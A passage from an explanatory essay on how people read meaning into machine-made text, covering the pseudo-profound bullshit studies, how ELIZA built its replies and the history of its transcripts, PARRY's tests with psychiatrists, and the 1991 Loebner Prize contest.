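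People rated how profound each sentence was from 1 to 5 ("not at all", "somewhat", "fairly", "definitely" and "very profound"). In the first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten random sentences. Their mean rating was 2.6, and about 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3. Later studies, with participants recruited online, added real tweets by Chopra, familiar kinds of motivational quotation ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and plain statements of fact ("Newborn babies require constant attention").

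| Study | People | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72, combined with the tweets | 2.72, combined with the random sentences | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

On average, people found the random sentences somewhat profound, and much more profound than plain facts, but they rated the quotations higher still. In the fourth study, the gap between the random sentences and the quotations was 0.84 points, slightly more than the typical spread in participants' average ratings. The third study found a smaller gap, but the lower of its two scores includes tweets written by a person.

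The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Four of the five points on the scale mean that a sentence is at least somewhat profound, and none means "this is nonsense". Pennycook and colleagues told people that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked them to think about what each might mean. The researchers acknowledge that a cooperative person would assume there was some meaning to find. Comparisons between kinds of sentence are safer, because people rated all of them on the same scale with the same instructions.

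Grammar matters here as well. The same buzzwords are plainly a jumble when rearranged as "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", but in their original order they look as if someone meant something by them. None of the four studies asked people to rate jumbled versions, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from grammar and how much from the words.

Careful reading is more likely to expose random text than empty text. Text from a Markov chain often contradicts itself if it runs on long enough, and an attentive reader will notice. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" makes no definite claim, so reading it more carefully may suggest more interpretations instead of revealing an error.

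### Who finds them profound

People who rated the random sentences highly tended to do worse on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. In the first study, the correlation with vocabulary was −0.37, so differences in vocabulary accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings. People who gave high ratings also tended to have more faith in intuition and stronger religious and paranormal beliefs.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, gave 672 people meaningless statements written by an AI and found that those with higher IQs tended to rate them as less profound (r = −0.28). Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, reviewed 451 articles and combined the eligible results in 12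 meta-analyses. They linked high ratings to lower cognitive ability, greater faith in intuition and stronger belief in the paranormal, as Dolan (2025) reports in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*. Age may help, as Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) found in *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty* that older adults were better than younger ones at telling such sentences from mundane ones, partly because they had larger vocabularies.

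A reader may rate a random sentence highly because they tend to give high ratings, or because they can't tell it from a meaningful one. Psychologists call the tendency to give high ratings bias, and the ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart sensitivity. Suppose one reader gives random sentences an average of 3.5 and motivational quotations 4.5, while another gives both 2. The first reader rates the random sentences higher, but is the only one who distinguishes them from the quotations.

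Pennycook and colleagues found signs of bias. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the plain statements, and they also rated the buzzword sentences more highly than the other participants did. To measure sensitivity, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating for the buzzword sentences from their average rating for the quotations. People who reasoned better had a somewhat larger difference in the third study (a correlation of 0.23). In the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10, which could easily be chance, although it rose to 0.19 when participants who knew of Chopra were excluded. Good reasoners in these studies gave lower ratings to nonsense fairly consistently, but the evidence that they were better at distinguishing it from meaningful sentences is weak.

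Research on misinformation also suggests a bias towards accepting claims. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* cites work in which people who found random sentences profound were readier to accept claims in general, but no worse at telling true ones from false ones. *Finding meaning in the clouds* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result. In three experiments with 627 people, those who saw patterns that weren't there also tended to find random sentences profound, but there was no such link for real patterns. People who were just quick to say "I see a pattern" should have reported more of the real ones too. Bias and difficulty telling real patterns from illusory ones are probably both at work, in proportions that may depend on the task.

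An experimenter can separate them only by including sentences that somebody meant. Some researchers now use a scale with both kinds of sentence. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes one with eight random sentences and six meaningful ones, which people rate from "nonsense" to "a lot of sense". The "nonsense" rating also gives participants the option that the earlier scale lacked.

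### Meaning that nobody intended

Calling the random sentences meaningless assumes that readers who found meaning in them were mistaken. The physician Craig Dalton objected to this assumption in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (2016). He describes reading "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She replied, "Wow – that's interesting, who said that?" He told her that a computer had, and she kept thinking about the sentence with pleasure.

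The sentence has a sensible Buddhist reading. Dalton explains that in Buddhism, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He argues that rating such a sentence in a few seconds is the wrong way to approach it, and that its effect on the reader matters more than its origin. A waterfall or falling leaves can also inspire people, although no one intended them to. However, Dalton got nothing from another sentence, about gaining access to "the quantum soup itself".

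Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit*. They agreed that readers can find meaning in random sentences, since their study depended on it. But they were using "bullshit" as a technical term for how a statement is produced, so a sentence produced without concern for truth is still bullshit even if a reader gets something out of it. They also tested an idea suggested by Dalton's argument, that reflective people might give higher ratings because they are better at constructing a meaning. If so, the effect should have been clearest for the sentences that were easiest to interpret, so they compared the five random sentences rated most profound in the second study with the five rated least profound. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both groups, and the correlation was stronger for the highest-rated sentences (−0.36) than for the lowest-rated ones (−0.23).

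This counts against the idea that high ratings usually came from deeper reflection, but it doesn't refute Dalton's point about his friend. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective readers may also have found meanings, but given low ratings because they realised they had supplied the meanings themselves. Readers who give a low rating may therefore be judging the author as much as the sentence. Dalton's friend began by asking who had said it. Learning that a computer had produced it at random didn't spoil her interpretation, which drew on years of Buddhist study, but it left no author to credit with the insight.

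## How ELIZA left the meaning to its user

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, used a short list of rules to build replies out of the user's own words. Its replies fitted what people typed far better than Garfinkel's random yeses and noes fitted his students' questions, although nothing in the program connected the words with what they were about.

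People used ELIZA through a typewriter connected to a large shared computer. The program took its keywords and rules from a separate file called a script, so it could also converse in German or Welsh. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who encourages patients to keep talking. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) points out that the name ELIZA has come to mean the program running this script.

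### From keyword to reply

Weizenbaum (1966) printed the whole DOCTOR script in *ELIZA* and explained how the program used it. ELIZA reads the user's text from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. As it reads, it swaps first-person and second-person words, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it ignores the rest of the text if it has already found a keyword, and otherwise discards what came before. It therefore replies to only one phrase.

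The program starts with the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program responded to "I", it might answer, "You say you know everybody laughed at you." Because "everybody" has a higher rank, it can ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" are often thinking of one person or event, and he had put this insight into the script beforehand.

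Each keyword leads to one or more *decomposition rules*, which are patterns for splitting the phrase into numbered parts. Each pattern comes with *reassembly rules*, which are templates for building a reply from those parts. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. In a template, a number stands for that part of the user's phrase. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program produces its reply as follows:

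| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Finds no keyword before the comma and discards "Well" | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swapping | Changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Keyword | Picks "my", which has rank 2 | The rules for "my" |
| Decomposition, first pattern | Looks for "your" and then a family word such as "mother" | No match |
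| Decomposition, second pattern | Applies (0 YOUR 0) | Part 1 is empty, part 2 is "your", part 3 is "boyfriend made you come here" |
| Reassembly | Fills in the template (YOUR 3) | "Your boyfriend made you come here" |

A little later she types, "I need some help, that much seems certain." The program drops the words after the comma and swaps the pronoun, which gives "you need some help". One pattern matches "you" followed by "want" or "need", and labels whatever follows as part 4. Its first template is "What would it mean to you if you got 4", so ELIZA replies, "What would it mean to you if you got some help". A therapist might well ask this, but the same rule would produce the same question about a new bicycle. The swapping is also mechanical and always turns "you" into "I", so a user who typed "I need you" could receive the reply "What would it mean to you if you got I".

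Each time a pattern matches, the program uses the next template on that pattern's list, returning to the first after it has used them all. This avoids repetition and can make a conversation seem to progress. When the woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. When she agrees that she is unhappy, ELIZA asks whether she thinks coming here will help her not to be unhappy. The two replies come from the first two templates for one pattern, and the words "coming here" are a fixed part of the second. Yet the conversation seems to have moved from sympathy to treatment, and "coming here" seems to refer to her earlier remark that her boyfriend made her come.

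How well ELIZA's replies fit also depends on luck. ELIZA answers "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother" with its first template for family words, "Tell me more about your family". It answers her next remark, "My mother takes care of me", with the second, "Who else in your family takes care of you", which sounds attentive. The second template repeats whatever follows the word "mother". If she had typed the remarks in the opposite order, the second reply would have been just "Who else in your family", because nothing follows "mother" in the other remark.

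### Stock phrases and stored sentences

When the program finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully", but sometimes it prints a sentence it saved earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program puts the words that follow it into one of four templates and saves the result. For the remark about the boyfriend, the template was "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your 3", where 3 stood for "boyfriend made you come here". Twelve remarks later, just after saying that her father was afraid of everybody, the woman typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA printed the saved sentence.

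This is the most impressive reply in the conversation, because it seems to connect her father, bullies in general and her boyfriend. But the program printed the oldest sentence it had saved because "Bullies" wasn't a keyword. "Potatoes" would have produced the same reply. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* notes that the program kept only the user's own sentence, not a conclusion about the user.

Weizenbaum wrote vaguely that "a certain counting mechanism" determined when the program used a saved sentence. In the original code, which Shrager found in Weizenbaum's papers with the help of an MIT archivist, a counter runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and the program uses a saved sentence only when the counter is at 4. Hay adds in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the program chooses among the four special templates based on the last word the user typed, not at random as Weizenbaum had stated.

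The code also explains another reply. The woman types that ELIZA isn't very aggressive, "but I think you don't want me to notice that". ELIZA asks what makes her think it is not very aggressive. Under the rules in Weizenbaum's paper, it should have repeated the rest of her sentence as well, but in the code the word "but" ends a phrase just as a comma does. The program therefore discarded her suspicion that it was hiding something, and a reader could easily mistake the omission for a therapist's tact.

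### Why a therapist needs to know so little

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption is the patient's own and could be wrong even with a human psychiatrist. It lets people keep feeling heard and understood, and they protect that feeling by crediting their conversation partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning.

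In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum reprinted the conversation and said he hoped his readers had found it smooth and natural. He then told them that any continuity they had noticed was "entirely illusionary", except in the final reply. Every earlier reply responded only to the remark just before it.

He also described how the illusion fails. People start with generous assumptions about their partner, and keep them as long as they can interpret the replies to fit. A puzzling reply may even raise their opinion, because they look for a subtler reason behind it. Garfinkel's students had defended their counsellor in a similar way. But if people have to invent too many explanations, or the explanations contradict each other, they may decide that the partner is "not, after all, as smart as I thought".

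Before starting, Weizenbaum's users were also told to imagine a problem, pretend to discuss it with a psychiatrist, and under no circumstances leave that role. These instructions helped the program. Weizenbaum admitted that its replies got worse remarkably quickly when someone left the role. A user who typed "What is two plus two" could get the reply "Why do you ask", which suits a psychiatrist but doesn't answer the question.

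In 1966 Weizenbaum proposed a stricter test of understanding: whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener should infer that he may be widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded nearly all of its input.

A year later, he argued that no test of understanding could be completely reliable. To be certain someone has understood you, you would have to share their entire life experience. People therefore settle for understanding that is good enough for some purpose, and he thought it reasonable to judge machines the same way.

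On this basis, Weizenbaum was willing to credit a later version of ELIZA with some understanding. It could calculate, and the user had given it rules for working out areas. When asked for the area of a ball with a radius of 10, it asked whether the ball was a circle. When the user said no, it suggested a sphere, and then gave the correct answer of about 1,257. His main objection to DOCTOR was therefore that it hid its failures to understand, whereas the calculating version asked for the information it lacked. The earlier program had shown how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgement that people could trust, and he wrote that "a certain danger lurks there."

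### A transcript in several versions

Most people's idea of how ELIZA performed comes from the conversation about the boyfriend, which Weizenbaum called typical. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared several versions of it. In a copy dated 22 March 1965 in the MIT archives, the woman doesn't mention her mother and hopes instead to get along with "father". She also says "He's right. I am unhappy", which became "It's true. I am unhappy" in 1966. "That much is clear", in another early version, became "that much seems certain". Some pages in the archive have handwritten corrections. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

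The small wording changes wouldn't have affected the replies, because under the published rules the program discards all four phrases. Changing the father to a mother is more serious, because it alters what the woman said about her life.

The philosopher Peter Millican also suspected Weizenbaum of having "cheated" over the "Bullies" reply, because it used the last of the four special templates and he had expected the first. *ELIZAGEN*, a website about the program's history, prints his complaint with an answer from the programmer Anthony Hay, who pointed out that, according to Weizenbaum's paper, the program didn't use these templates in order. Hay's reconstruction of ELIZA gives exactly the published replies when someone types in the woman's half of the conversation.

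ELIZA could therefore have produced these replies, but this doesn't show that anyone typed those remarks in that order. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly made up the conversation for the paper or heavily edited a real one. The transcript is good evidence of what the rules could do with suitable remarks, but not of what an ordinary user would have experienced.

### The secretary who asked for privacy

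The best-known story about ELIZA's effect on people is about Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. She typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Some later accounts are more dramatic, such as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, in which she "insisted that he leave".

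Weizenbaum's word is the only evidence for the story. Berry and Ciston at first considered whether he had invented the secretary or combined several people into one. In August 2024 they added that they were now highly certain they knew her name. They also warn that writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the transcript. A former colleague of Weizenbaum's has claimed that the two women were the same person, but Berry and Ciston haven't confirmed this.

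Even if the story is accurate, it shows less than people often think. Weizenbaum says she knew she was talking to a machine. She may have felt that it understood her, or she may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing about herself. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them.

Reports of other users' reactions vary. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA wasn't human, but he didn't say how many. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* includes the programmer Jeff Barnett's recollection of a demonstration for two psychology professors. They laughed and kept saying that the program was perfect, and one of them finally explained that it was perfect for showing students how *not* to do this kind of therapy.

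### The hospital conversations

The psychiatric researchers Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch used ELIZA in experiments at Massachusetts General Hospital, published in 1967. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes them as saying that the program allowed "the stabilization of one party" in a two-party conversation. When two people talk, each affects how the other behaves. If a program following fixed rules takes one side, researchers can more confidently attribute differences between conversations to the people on the other side. Quarton, McGuire and Lorch thought that arguments about whether the computer was intelligent might distract from this use.

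In a short sample conversation that Berry and Ciston reprint, a subject says, "I have been very depressed," and the program asks to hear more about "these feelings". The subject explains that they usually start on the way to work. The program replies, "Could you elaborate a little bit", and the subject begins to elaborate. The reply would have fit almost anything the subject could have said.

In 2024, researchers working on ELIZA's history found printouts of the hospital conversations among Garfinkel's papers, together with the script, a slightly altered one called YapYap. As far as they know, these are the only surviving conversations between real people and the original program. When they ran the script, it reproduced the conversations exactly, so nobody had improved the replies. That makes the printouts better evidence than Weizenbaum's published example. However, a transcript can't show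 what a subject believed, because someone who thinks a machine is replying may type the same words as someone who thinks a doctor is.

### The other violinist

By 1976, Weizenbaum had reached a harsher conclusion about ELIZA's users. In a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists three reactions that had shocked him: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed the program had solved the problem of understanding language.

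Garfinkel took a different view. During a stay at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, he discussed ELIZA with the hospital researchers. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he agreed with Weizenbaum that the program was not mysterious, since anyone could find out exactly what it did to a piece of text. But he argued that it supplied only half of an exchange. To understand what ELIZA was doing, he said, people also had to look at "the other violinist", the person who took its words as a reply and continued the conversation.

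Garfinkel thought that ELIZA's users supplied the meaning competently, with the same conversational habits that his students had applied to random answers. People need these habits because nobody says everything they mean, and they assume that their partner is competent until they have reason to think otherwise. ELIZA had none of these skills, but Garfinkel considered the sense its users made of its replies a real achievement.

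Back at the University of California, Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student William Korn experimented in 1969 with LYRIC, a similar program designed for teaching. They tried to make conversations break down, because a breakdown would reveal what users normally do to keep a conversation going. In one session, Garfinkel typed little except hesitations such as "Uh" and "Um", and the printout ended with "MACHINE DOWN". Korn typed the words of a Beatles song until LYRIC printed an apology and a message saying that it had to return control to its supervisor. He also wrote a script that answered "Your what?" when a sentence contained "my", and two others that randomised the replies.

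Fifteen of these sessions survive. Garfinkel and Korn knew exactly what kind of program they were using, so the sessions don't show how ordinary users behave. Garfinkel didn't get the grant he had applied for and never published the work. In one of his notes, he distinguishes having a conversation for the first time, without knowing what will come next, from reading the finished printout. ELIZA's reputation depends largely on people reading a printout that Weizenbaum had edited.

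Weizenbaum and Garfinkel agreed about more than the word "delusional" suggests. In 1966 Weizenbaum had himself called the knowledge and insight that users saw in ELIZA "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". They differed over whether the user had made a mistake, a question Garfinkel left aside on principle. In a 1964 discussion, the sociologist Erving Goffman had argued that sociologists should correct people who believe in witches. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist's job was to explain how people make witches real for one another. This approach works well for explaining how a conversation with ELIZA keeps going, but it can't establish whether ELIZA understood, which someone relying on its advice would need to know.

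"Delusional" is still too strong for most of the evidence. The secretary knew ELIZA was a program, and Weizenbaum had told other users to pretend it was a psychiatrist. *Beyond humanism* makes a similar objection about present-day companion and mental health chatbots, most of which advertise that they are artificial. Someone who knows a chatbot is artificial can still be wrong about how much it understands, but that is a milder error than mistaking it for a person.

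### What ELIZA was for

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret a machine's words, and never meant to build a chatbot. The full title of the 1966 paper supports this, since it calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication". Weizenbaum's 1962 article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" also supports it. In that article, he described a simple method for playing the board game gomoku, and joked that one could measure the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by how long it fooled them.

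Weizenbaum also proposed experiments in the 1966 paper. He suggested leading people to believe that someone in another room was typing ELIZA's replies, then making the program gradually worse to find out when they stopped believing it. Other people would know from the start that they were talking to a machine, and the experimenter would ask what they came to believe about it. He called some users' reluctance to accept that ELIZA wasn't human "a striking form of Turing's test", and asked how to make such a test more rigorous. In the MIT archives, researchers found an unpublished outline with his signature for further work on how people can feel understood when the other side has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

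Weizenbaum was clearly interested in how people interpret machines, but it is harder to show that this was his main reason for writing ELIZA. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for her history of artificial intelligence, wrote that he intended the program to simulate or caricature a therapist's conversation. In *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, Hay compared early drafts of the script with the published one and found that it gradually got better at hiding the program's lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan". Weizenbaum's next version could calculate and teach, and he never carried out the experiments on belief.

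ELIZA then spread in versions that had little to do with research. Soon after the 1966 paper appeared, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote his own from the published description, and it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed another, short enough for owners of the first home computers to type in. Both were copies of the therapist, and few of the people who used them saw Weizenbaum's original program.

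## How a role excuses a program's mistakes

Weizenbaum made ELIZA a therapist because a therapist can ask an ignorant question without seeming ignorant. Later programmers gave their programs other roles, including a psychiatric patient, a joker, a seven-year-old girl and a foreign teenager. Each role lets the judge attribute certain mistakes to the character, so those mistakes are weaker evidence that the witness is a machine.

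How much a role weakens the evidence from a mistake depends on how often a person in that role would make the same mistake. Suppose a program gives senseless replies 40% of the time, an ordinary person 2% of the time, and a confused patient 30% of the time. A judge reads ten replies from a witness, four of them senseless. If the judge initially thought the witness was equally likely to be the program or an ordinary person, the odds are now more than 8,000 to 1 that it is the program. If the choice was between the program and the patient, the odds are only about 5 to 4 for the program. A judge who completely excuses the senseless replies and counts only the six sensible ones will favour the patient by about 5 to 2.

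### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built a program called PARRY in the early 1970s to simulate a paranoid patient. It embodied his theory that paranoid people constantly look for signs that others mean to harm or humiliate them. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*

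PARRY compared each sentence the interviewer typed with stored word patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. This classification changed three numbers, which stood for fear, anger and mistrust.

| The interviewer types | PARRY's classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "You are mentally ill" | Humiliation | Anger and mistrust rise |
| "You belong in a hospital" | Subjugation | Anger and mistrust rise |
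| "We will give you electric shock" | Physical threat | Fear and mistrust rise |
| "I would like to help you" | Benevolence | All three fall |

The program then used the classification, the topics so far and the three numbers to pick a reply from lists of sentences that its programmers had written in advance. After an insult, for example, high anger with moderate fear and mistrust led to a hostile reply such as "Do you know what you are doing?" Colby's team could run a strong version, which simulated a patient who had delusions about the Mafia and became upset quickly, or a weak version, whose replies only hinted at suspicion.

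If PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, went on with the current topic or started a new one. Most people would seem odd if they kept doing this, but a wary patient might well do it.

### Testing PARRY on psychiatrists

Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes tests his group ran in 1972. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program PARRY and a paranoid hospital patient over a teletype, believing that both were patients. Half met the program first. Only three patients took part, one of them six times. After each reply, the psychiatrists rated its paranoia from 0 to 9, then rated the patient overall. An assistant helped PARRY by correcting the psychiatrists' spelling before their questions reached the program.

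One psychiatrist interviewing the strong version raised his overall rating to 9 when the program asked whether he knew how the underworld operated. Later he asked whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." He noticed the non sequitur, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He gave this reply only 2 for paranoia, but kept his overall rating at 9 until the end of the interview.

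Another psychiatrist remarked that a real patient's answers were at least more appropriate than those of the "previous patient". Since each psychiatrist interviewed one real patient and PARRY, the previous patient must have been the program. He noticed a difference between them but had no reason to think one was a machine.

The group also sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, of whom 33 returned usable ratings. Each read interviews with PARRY, with a paranoid patient and with a patient who wasn't paranoid. Nearly all the ratings for the patient who wasn't paranoid were zero, so the typed format alone didn't make someone seem paranoid. When Colby combined these readers' ratings with the interviewers', PARRY was rated more paranoid than the patient in 15 of the 35 comparisons that weren't tied. The strong version of PARRY seemed more paranoid than the patients, and the weak version seemed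 less paranoid.

Colby's group then asked people, for the first time, to pick out the machine. They mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to psychiatrists and then to computer scientists. They later repeated the test with RANDOM-PARRY, a version that picked PARRY's sentences at random, ignoring what the interviewer had typed.

| Program | Readers | Sent to | Replies | Correct |
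|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | Psychiatrists | 100 | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| PARRY | Computer scientists | 100 | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| RANDOM-PARRY | Psychiatrists | 200 | 69 | 34 (49%) |

RANDOM-PARRY was a control, and it passed as easily as PARRY did. Colby concluded that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak". Garfinkel's students had also made sense of random replies, but he hadn't compared these with a real person's. In Colby's test, readers saw both and still did no better than chance at telling them apart.

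Colby also asked readers to rate the transcripts for various symptoms, and *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) gives some of the results. On a scale of thought disorder from 0 to 9, the random version averaged 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. Readers could therefore tell that the random replies made less sense, but apparently many took this as a symptom of illness instead of a sign of a machine.

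These tests were easier for PARRY than a Turing test would have been. The readers couldn't ask questions, and the interviewers hadn't tried to expose a program because they didn't know there was one. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves. The samples were also small. With 41 replies, the 51% figure is compatible with a true success rate as high as 66%.

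In 1979 Jon Heiser, Colby and others answered part of this objection by having psychiatrists conduct the interviews and decide which interviewee was PARRY. Five of the ten decided correctly, according to *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016). Ten verdicts are too few to show that the psychiatrists were guessing. Even if each had a 70% chance of identifying PARRY, five or fewer would be right in about 15% of such experiments.

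### The unplugged typewriter

In a 1974 letter, Weizenbaum mocked the PARRY experiments by announcing a model of infantile autism that could run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". The model never responded, which matched his caricature of autism as a condition in which the patient doesn't respond at all.

The joke shows that a machine can match a patient's behaviour without explaining anything about the patient. No judge could tell a patient who says nothing from a silent typewriter, even by rating individual symptoms. PARRY's role hid many, though not all, of the failures that would normally expose a program.

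In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby responded to objections similar to those in Weizenbaum's letter, though he didn't mention the letter. He agreed that asking judges to find the machine wasn't a demanding test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". He also called it a truism that a program can behave like a patient without having the same internal mechanisms. He wrote that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because its knowledge was too limited.

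Colby saw the tests as a way to find the model's faults and improve it. In one set of ratings, psychiatrists scored PARRY higher than they scored patients for failing to understand language, and lower for delusions. The strong and weak versions also differed as his theory predicted, whereas an unplugged typewriter has no settings to compare. This is a reasonable defence of PARRY as a model of paranoia, but it doesn't support the popular claim that PARRY passed the Turing test, a result Colby himself didn't think meant much.

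### Whimsical conversation

Colby also entered a program in the first Loebner Prize contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York businessman, had founded the prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the contest. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so they gave each witness a single topic. Judges had to keep to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

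The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the event, lists the six programs' topics in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) as burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, problems in relationships, second-grade school subjects and "whimsical conversation". Two humans talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing. Ten members of the public, none with special knowledge of computing, spent about seven minutes with each program and human. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

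Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist III won with the whimsical topic. It ranked third, behind the two humans, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. Like ELIZA, it repeated much of what people typed, often getting the pronouns wrong. When a judge asked whether it made a living by saying unpredictable things, it replied, "In all things it is better to hope than to despair," and added that it wished it could take a nap.

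Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. When Weintraub's program ignored a question, the judge could take this as whimsy, and could take a random reply that happened to fit as wit. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for using it. Epstein told Discover (1992) that people tolerate "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and accept them as human even when they talk nonsense.

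A role excuses only the mistakes that someone in that role might make. One program played Lori, a girl of about seven. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) quotes its conversation with a judge, Rose-Ann San Martino. When she asked about maths, the program replied, "Acts are the way we make changes," and it gave the same answer when she asked about learning to read. A child might well not know the answer to either question, but is unlikely to say that. San Martino thought she was talking to "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program", and only one of the ten judges thought Lori was human.

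The press reported that a computer had fooled half the panel, which was true only of Weintraub's program. The judges mistook a program for a human in eight of 60 verdicts (13%), and a human for a machine in three of 20, by Shieber's count. They were therefore about six times as likely to call a person human as to call a program human, so even these inexperienced judges could usually tell them apart.

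Some of the eight errors may also have come from the judges' instructions. The organisers had told the judges that there were at least two humans. They had planned to use four, but technical problems left only two. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human to follow the instructions. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the errors. Epstein replied that the instructions could have forced only two, which Shieber took as agreement. Epstein also pointed out that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one real person, but Shieber attributed this to the program's whimsical role.

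### A prize for bigger springs

Shieber mainly objected that the contest rewarded the wrong kind of work. He contrasted it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer founded in 1959 and an American team won in 1977. The necessary science already existed when the prize was founded, so the prize encouraged engineers to use it. Shieber then imagined an annual flying contest in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner attaches springs to his shoes, and everyone else spends the next year building bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing. After 25 years, the organisers announce that flight has made little progress.

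Epstein had said much the same about conversational programs after the 1991 contest, because the entries seemed little better than ELIZA. Shieber disagreed. Researchers had learned a lot about language since ELIZA, but that knowledge didn't yet make a program better at small talk.

He also argued that the restrictions had made the test meaningless. Limiting the topic took away the judge's freedom to raise any subject, but it didn't give the programs a clear task. It was also hard to say where a topic ended. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether the question was allowed, Clay answered, "His brooding," and returned to Shakespeare.

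Loebner defended the contest in *why a loebner prize*. His main aim was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never formally tried. He argued that the prize would also encourage research. Someone would win every year, so entrants could work on long-term projects knowing there would be future contests, and weak winners would encourage others to enter. He added that even work on springs might have been useful, because better springs would have spared Mozart a painful coach journey to Vienna in 1781.

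Loebner was right that holding a contest would reveal practical problems, such as a topic that could excuse any answer. But Shieber had the better argument about research, because the language models that passed Turing tests decades later grew out of work on predicting text, not programs built to win the prize.

### A boy from Ukraine

Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues gave their program, Eugene Goostman, the role of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges could excuse gaps in his knowledge because of his age, and clumsy sentences and misunderstandings because English was his second language. He could still joke, change the subject and ask questions.

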